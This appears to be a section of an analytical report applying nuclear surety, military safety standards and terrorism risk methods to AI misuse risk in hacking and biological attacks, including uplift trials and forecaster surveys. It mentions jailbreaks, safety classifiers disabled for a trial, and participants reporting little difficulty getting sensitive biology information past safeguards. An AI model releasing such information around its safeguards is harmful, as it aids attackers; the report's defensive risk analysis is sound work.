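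Delaying an intruder helps only if guards respond in time. If they need one hour to retake a building, a lock that holds the intruder for two hours does its job, even though the intruder would eventually defeat it. The same lock fails if the guards need three hours. The Department of Energy therefore requires measures for recapture, which means regaining a weapon while it is still on the site, and for recovery after someone has taken it away. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues likewise treated an AI model's safeguards as a delay.

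People are part of the system too. The Department of Defense requires continuous evaluation of the reliability of everyone involved in nuclear operations, and some tasks require two people. The advantage of pairs is easy to calculate. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse access to a weapon. Among 10,000 people who can each act alone, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

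If the same people work in 5,000 random pairs and both members must cooperate, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000. The calculation assumes that dishonest people do not arrange to work together and that neither member of a pair can deceive or threaten the other.

The instruction also separates knowledge of how someone might bypass a weapon's protections from access to the weapon. People cleared for Sigma 14, a category of secrets that covers this knowledge, may not serve on two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

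### Khlaaf's case for the military standard

Khlaaf argued in 2023 that AI developers should build their risk assessments on a system-level method such as MIL-STD-882E. In Khlaaf's view, safety is being confused with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement, which states what the system is supposed to do, whereas safety engineers ask what harm could follow even if the system does it. A developer who has shown that a model follows its instructions has shown that it meets a requirement, but still has to do the safety analysis.

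The rocket launcher supports this argument because its makers could prove that it fires straight every time without learning what happens to the soldier standing behind it.

Khlaaf gives an example entry for a language model, in which the hazard is that the model produces text with biases that harm some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity as Critical and the probability as Occasional, which would be a Serious risk in the military matrix. As with the launcher, no component has to fail for the harm to occur, and Khlaaf prefers the military standard largely because it covers the behaviour of the whole system.

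Engineers need a tolerable level of risk to aim for, and Khlaaf concedes that it is hard to set one for a model whose failures are new and hard to count. Khlaaf also concedes that many techniques for gaining confidence in ordinary software do not carry over to machine-learning models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. MIL-STD-882E has a version of the first problem even for conventional software. The Department of Defense holds that past data cannot provide the failure probability of a single software function, so engineers rate software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware.

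#### An attacker as the user

Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network. Khlaaf defines hazards as conditions that can result in a system producing harm. This definition doesn't mention plans or intentions, and Khlaaf allows security threats to count as hazards. Under these definitions, the model's hacking ability belongs in the hazard log.

MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as unintentional harm, so an attack using an AI model falls outside the definition, as the grenade's intended damage does. The standard lets a programme adapt its severity and probability tables with approval, but its definitions are mandatory. An AI company has no Pentagon contract binding it to those definitions, so it could change them. Replacing "unintentional" with "unauthorised" would fix most of the problem, and engineers already use that word in nuclear surety. Khlaaf's argument therefore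 holds, but the standard needs this amendment before it can be used as Khlaaf proposes.

The software ratings need more than a change of wording. The standard has five categories of control:

| Software that... | Category | Required work if the mishap is Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Controls hardware with no chance for anyone to step in | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth testing |
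| Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard | 2 | The same |
| Needs someone or something else to complete its command | 3 | The same without analysis of the code |
| Provides safety-related information for decisions | 4 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth testing |
| Has no control and provides no safety-significant information | 5 | None |

It seems right that an AI agent that sends commands to real machines could belong in category 1. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison controls no hardware, so it would go in category 4 at most, and an engineer who thought only of accidents could put it in category 5 and analyze it no further. The scale works for a weapon because the software's decisions are dangerous when nobody can correct them. In the chatbot example, the danger comes from the poisoner, who makes every decision.

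Khlaaf's other main proposal fits misuse better. Engineers of self-driving cars define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is meant to work, such as motorways in clear weather. Khlaaf wants AI developers to do the same and to assess each intended use separately, because nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every possible task. Aviation authorities likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

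For a hacking model, the domain could be "tests of networks whose owners have agreed". The earlier analyses missed a successful break-in because they had no such statement of intent. But an attacker will use the model outside this domain on purpose. A car needs to detect changes in its surroundings, such as fog, that take it outside its domain. For the model, the change is in who is using it and whether they have permission, which a developer has to find out by other means.

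### Access for vetted users

In 2026 AI companies began to limit who could use their strongest cyber models. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives people and companies that verify their identity more freedom to use its models for security work. Anthropic initially did not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

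Like use control, these programmes are meant to let the right people use a dangerous ability without delay, and to keep everyone else out or slow them down. They also handle the grenade problem in the same way, by counting a break-in as misuse when nobody authorised it, whatever the model's condition. The comparison is weaker for what the companies have to control.

People can count nuclear weapons and notice if one is missing, and the Department of Energy has programmes to recover it. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and nobody can recover every copy. A stolen weapon also still contains its lock, but a stolen model loses the identity checks and filters that run on the developer's computers. The Department of Energy requires research into technologies that would make unauthorised use of a weapon impossible without remanufacturing it. The closest equivalent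 for AI is filtering the training data, which has worked much less well for hacking than for biology.

AI models are also used far more often than nuclear weapons. The President has to authorise any use of a nuclear weapon, and that order may never come, whereas a vetted security company might run a model thousands of times a day. The developer cannot approve each run, so it approves the customer once and then watches for abuse. This approach makes the initial check far more important and gives less protection against an employee who changes sides later or a criminal who steals an account. If one user in 10,000 is dishonest and 10,000 vetted users can each act alone, the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 63%, as calculated earlier. A vetted user also has the means of attack and, often, detailed knowledge of the target's weaknesses, which the military tries to keep separate.

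Developers could borrow the idea of a second person for the riskiest work. Before a model attacks a live system, for example, the developer could require the system's owner to confirm the test by placing a code on the machine. An attacker would then need control of the target before the attack began. The rule would not help when a model only studies source code for flaws, since anyone can download the source code of a program such as PHP and examine it.

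The authority is the hardest part to copy. American nuclear weapons have a single authority, known to everyone in the chain of command, while a break-in with an AI model may involve several. The developer decides who gets the model, the owner of a network decides who may test it, and a government can overrule both, as the United States did in June 2026 when its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. These authorities can easily disagree. A spy agency might have its own government's permission to enter a foreign network whose owner would refuse, and the developer would have to decide whether to call that use authorised.

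## Estimating the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack

American nuclear rules set numerical limits for accidents but none for deliberate misuse. People deciding how strictly to guard an AI model would still like a number, such as the yearly chance that someone uses it in a biological attack. The reactor's engineers multiplied the expected runaways per year by the chance that the protection would fail. The equivalent for an attack is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds.

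For a reactor, the inputs can come from experience. If a manufacturer follows 1,000 similar valves for ten years and counts 35 dangerous failures, the estimated rate is 0.0035 failures per valve-year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0024 to 0.0049. These records are a fair guide to how other similar valves will perform, and publishing the inspection schedule doesn't make valves fail more often.

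Nobody has records from a thousand similar attackers. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes a deliberately caused epidemic as unprecedented. If 50 years pass without an event, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 6% a year. Even that limit applies to a period when would-be attackers had no capable AI models. Attackers can also choose to wait for a better tool, copy someone else's method, or give up when they hear of a new safeguard.

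### Ladkin's objection to a probability of motive

In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin argues that engineers should not assign a probability to motivation. Suppose a program has a flaw that lets it enter a dangerous state. A safety engineer can ask how often this happens in ordinary use and expect a stable frequency, but a security engineer has to ask whether somebody wants to make it happen. Ladkin gives the example of an attacker who has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to do damage somewhere. No engineering concept can help anyone estimate the probability of that state of mind. Motives can also change within a week while the program stays the same.

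Ladkin's alternative records what is possible. It gives each vulnerability one of five levels, based on how many barriers remain between an attacker and the harm.

| Level | The situation | What an attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody knows of the vulnerability | To discover it, devise an exploit and find a way in |
| 2 | Somebody knows of it, but no exploit exists | An exploit and perhaps a way in |
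| 3 | An exploit exists | A way in, if the exploit has to run inside the system |
| 4 | A way in exists | To install the exploit |
| 5 | The exploit is inside the system | To set it off, unless it runs by itself |

The engineer combines the level with the severity of the hazard, and notes whether the attack comes through the system's normal services or requires changing the system. The PHP flaw from 2024 rose from level 2 to level 3 when researchers worked out how to run code with it. A jailbreak uses the chat service that the developer already offers, so the attacker does not need to install anything. Level 3 is the highest level for attacks that come through normal services.

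An engineer can check a level by looking for the exploit, which is much better than guessing at motives. But the scale is coarse, since a jailbreak known to one researcher and one posted on a public forum are both at level 3. Also, Ladkin designed the scale for software, where one exploit may be enough to cause the harm. A biological attack requires somebody to succeed at a long series of physical tasks, and a working jailbreak is only a small part of what they need.

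### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American agencies protecting infrastructure from terrorists have often used a formula that includes the motive as a number:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

One formula for the risk of an attack multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores connections between the three numbers.

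Suppose a guard is away from a building half the time, and a break-in succeeds only when the guard is away. If there is a 10% chance of an attempt on any given day, the formula gives a 10% × 50% = 5% chance of a successful break-in. But if the burglar watches the building and comes only when the guard is away, the true chance is 10%. If the burglar always came while the guard was there, it would be zero. The average threat and average vulnerability are the same in all three cases.

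Cox also warns against adding up risks calculated in this way or using them to divide a budget. If a vault of gold has two equally weak doors, adding the doors' risks counts the loss of the same gold twice. Reinforcing one door then appears to halve the total risk, but a thief can use the other. A developer who adds a filter could make a similar mistake by assuming that every attacker who leaves has been stopped, when some have moved to an openly released model.

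#### When the attacker learns more than the defender

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows that an estimate can become wrong because attackers learn of it. If they know which attacks the defender considers most likely, they may avoid those and choose one ranked as less likely. The estimate can also mislead when it stays secret.

In their example, an attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or the deaths from both to 200,000. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose the plan more likely to succeed will recommend spending everything on defending against B.

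Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. In 40% of cases the answer is no, and the attacker switches to A. The expected number of lives saved is then

$$\text{Defend B only:}\quad 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000$$

$$\text{Defend both:}\quad 0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000$$

Splitting the budget is better, even though neither success probability was wrong. If the attacker's research could shift the odds only a little, the original advice would still be right. The defender therefore needs to know what the attacker can find out, which could change if the attacker has an AI model that is good at research.

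#### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security tried to quantify the risk of bioterrorism in an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents. At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment. The committee's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), lists mathematical mistakes that had corrupted results, as well as models that were far more detailed than the data could support.

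Five committee members explain the main objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). Experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices of target and weapon as they would to an earthquake or a reactor failure, and the assessment multiplied these small probabilities. Parnell and colleagues argue that the same method, applied before September 2001, would have rated an aircraft attack on the World Trade Center as insignificant. The attackers had picked a plan that suited their aims rather than a target at random.

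The complaint about small numbers is only partly persuasive, since any particular plan is unlikely in advance and a complete assessment would add up the probabilities of all the plans. The complaint about choice is stronger. If the government prepares thoroughly for the agent at the top of the list, a terrorist may switch to the second, but the assessment would still use the experts' original probabilities.

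The committee proposed models that calculate the attacker's best response to each defence, and Cox also recommends such models. They rely on assumptions about what attackers want and know, which are at least easier to discuss than a guess about what attackers will do. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments.

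### One uncertain number

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the attack rate. Without an AI model, people make 0.5 attempts a year and 2% of them succeed. With the model, they make 0.6 attempts and 5% succeed:

$$0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01 \qquad\qquad 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$$

The model triples the rate, from one attack every 100 years to about one every 33. Most of the increase comes from the higher chance of success, which researchers can study with experiments. They have no comparable way to measure how many people will attempt an attack.

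Suppose the number of attempts could be ten times lower or higher than 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table assumes that the AI model changes only the chance of success.

| Attempts a year | Attacks a year without the model | Attacks a year with the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

With the AI model, the estimate ranges from one attack every 400 years to one every four years. The model raises the chance of success by three percentage points in every row, so researchers could measure that increase perfectly and still not know which row is right.

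### Doing without an attack rate

An analyst can stop before the uncertain step of estimating how likely an attempt is, and report the risk given an attempt, which rises from 2% to 5% in the example. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) makes this easy because it assesses the consequences of an attack and the target's weaknesses first, and estimates the likelihood of a threat in a separate, later phase.

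The chance of success per attempt can mislead if the model changes who makes the attempts. Suppose that without the model, one expert tries each year, with a 10% chance of success. With the model, the expert's chance rises to 12%, and four novices also try, each with a 1% chance. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.10 to 0.16 a year, but the average chance of success per attempt falls from 10% to 3.2%. Someone who saw only the average would think the risk had fallen.

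Analysts can estimate the chance of an attack separately for each kind of attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares attackers to people who start with different parts of a ladder already built. A trained scientist with a laboratory may need only a little help from a model, while a novice with the same model may still lack skills, materials and equipment.

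Nuclear regulators use a different approach, the design-basis threat. They describe the attackers a site must withstand, including their number, weapons and skills, and whether an employee helps them. The operator then has to show that the site's defences would stop these attackers. Clymer and colleagues similarly limited their safety case for an AI model to novices working alone.

A design-basis threat gives engineers a definite requirement without requiring them to estimate a yearly attack rate. The regulator still considers likelihood when it chooses which attacker to design against, because it will leave out groups that seem too rare or too expensive to stop. A safeguard that meets the requirement may also fail completely against a slightly more skilled attacker.

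The car security standard ISO/SAE 21434 rates the feasibility of an attack from very low to high. Engineers can base the rating on the time the attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the product, and how much opportunity there is. They combine the rating with the severity of the damage to assess the risk. If an expert needed seven hours to get past an AI safeguard, the attack would get a lower feasibility rating than if the expert needed ten minutes, other things being equal.

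Such ratings let engineers compare defences, but an easy attack is not necessarily common. For example, almost anyone could let down a stranger's tyres, but few people do. The ratings also go out of date when a new AI model can supply expertise that an attacker once needed years to acquire.

### What controlled trials can measure

Uplift trials can supply the conditional part of the estimate, at least for the people and tasks they include. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that stood in for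 parts of a more dangerous project.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

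Hong and colleagues then did an unplanned analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably. People with AI models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

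If the interval applied to the 2% chance in the invented example, the chance with AI would be between about 1.5% and 5.2%. Even after an inconclusive trial, this range is much narrower than the hundredfold uncertainty about attempts. The comparison is rough because a real project has several stages. If a model made each of three independent stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high.

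#### Larger effects on paper

The effect was much larger for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts restricted to the internet on three of the four collections that allowed a comparison.

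The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice work, which is a small group to generalise from. Nearly 90% of participants with AI models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

CSIS reports a similar study by AISI, in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan than those without one. The ratio of probabilities is smaller. For example, if 10% succeeded without the model, about 34% would succeed with it, or 3.4 times as many.

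These studies are consistent with the laboratory trial, because a person can write a sound plan and still fail to carry it out. A developer who used only the written tests would probably overestimate what novices could do, but the laboratory trial alone might not show how quickly AI had removed the need to know the theory.

The laboratory trial was also expensive and slow. It cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year, according to an account by one of the trial's organisers (METR, 2026). Four new leading models came out while it was running. METR suggests running a trial of this kind about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model.

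METR also warns that nobody knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real misuse. They may underestimate it if participants are slow to learn how to use AI, or if better tools appear later. But Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and its supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain, so their trial could also overestimate it. They did not study trained scientists, whom AI might help in quite different ways. Even a good trial cannot measure how many people want to carry out an attack, because its participants are volunteers whom the researchers recruited.

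### What experts and models estimate

When there are no records to count, researchers can ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that human action would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

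The experts also thought safeguards could be very effective. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts do advanced laboratory work they couldn't do before, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Tests by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

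The institute later asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of the laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the forecasters' median predictions with the actual result in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Completed the core tasks with the internet only | Completed them with AI models too |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
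| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Prediction of the whole group | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the laboratory work best but made the least accurate predictions, though there were only 17 of them. Experts had underestimated how well AI could do on a written test and overestimated what novices could do with its help.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would be 0.7%, roughly double the original estimate, so the forecasters expected the risk to rise by a smaller factor than novices' success in the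 laboratory.

Both surveys count accidental releases from laboratories as human-caused, so neither estimates the chance of a deliberate attack alone. The first group's median estimate was 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, but after AI had passed it, the second group's starting estimate was 0.3%. The groups were different and the questions were not identical, but the gap is a reason for caution about what experts say they would believe in a hypothetical case.

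#### Splitting the estimate into factors

Righetti divides the problem into six factors: how many people have the education and money, how many could do the laboratory work, how many would overcome the practical obstacles, how many would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people it would kill. The estimate covers individuals and very small groups, but not states. It rises from 0.15% a year to about 1.0% a year if AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates do the laboratory work and helps with planning, and no further safeguards are added.

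The second figure has a 90% interval from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%. That agreement is reassuring about the method, but the reviewers had seen Righetti's reasoning, and they too had little direct evidence.

Righetti rates the quality of the evidence on how many people would attempt an attack as low, and notes that security agencies may have private data. The risk model assumes that fewer than one qualified person in a million would try in a given year. If the assumed shares were all ten times too low, the estimated risk would also be ten times too low, because the model multiplies its factors.

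SaferAI, a French non-profit, has found the same weakness in estimates of cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different attacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. The general method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), starts with the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change given an AI model's test scores. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total risk.

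For one of the nine attacks, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1 while a number of attempts has no such limit. Murray and colleagues also had AI models play the part of experts, and the models gave similar probabilities but often predicted smaller increases in the other factors.

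Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, which is harder when one expert has written "moderate" and another "serious".

### Decisions that cannot wait for a number

Murray and colleagues make a good case against leaving likelihood out altogether. If developers measure only what a model can do, they cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether it reduces it enough. A company that would spend $30 million on safeguards but not $3 billion has made at least an implicit judgement about likelihood.

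Ladkin's argument survives this reply in a narrower form. It concerns what engineers can establish from the system in front of them. A government can still judge how many people might try, using intelligence that engineers do not have, and combine that judgement with the engineers' figure for the chance of success. Each method supports a different kind of decision:

| Method | A decision it can support |
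|---|---|
| Ladkin's levels | Which known weakness to repair first |
| Risk given an attempt | Which of two models, or two safeguards, gives a particular attacker less help |
| Design-basis threat | Whether a safeguard is good enough against a stated attacker |
| Feasibility rating | Where an extra obstacle would slow attackers most |
| Expert estimates and models with several factors | Which assumptions to investigate, and whether a risk is large enough to deserve the effort |

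A decision-maker can often manage with a rough answer about attempts. Suppose a safeguard costs 30 million dollars a year and returns the chance of success from 5% to 2%, and an attack would do 10 billion dollars of damage. The safeguard pays for itself if the number of attempts a year, $a$, satisfies

$$a \times (0.05 - 0.02) \times 10\text{ billion} > 30\text{ million} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a > 0.1$$

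The question is now whether people would make more than one attempt every ten years, which is easier to answer than exactly how many they would make.

If even that is uncertain, Brown and Cox suggest choosing the action whose worst expected loss is smallest across all the plausible probabilities. With 5 attempts a year, the expected loss is 2.5 billion dollars without the safeguard and 1.03 billion with it, including its cost. With 0.05 attempts a year, the safeguard costs about 15 million dollars more than it saves. The rule therefore favours the safeguard, though a fuller calculation would also count the harmless research that the safeguard blocks.

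This rule depends mostly on the top of the range. Someone could justify stricter safeguards by arguing for 50 attempts a year instead of 5, or justify having none by arguing that anything above 0.05 is unrealistic. No trial of the AI model can show which figure is right, so the people who set the range need to publish their reasons.
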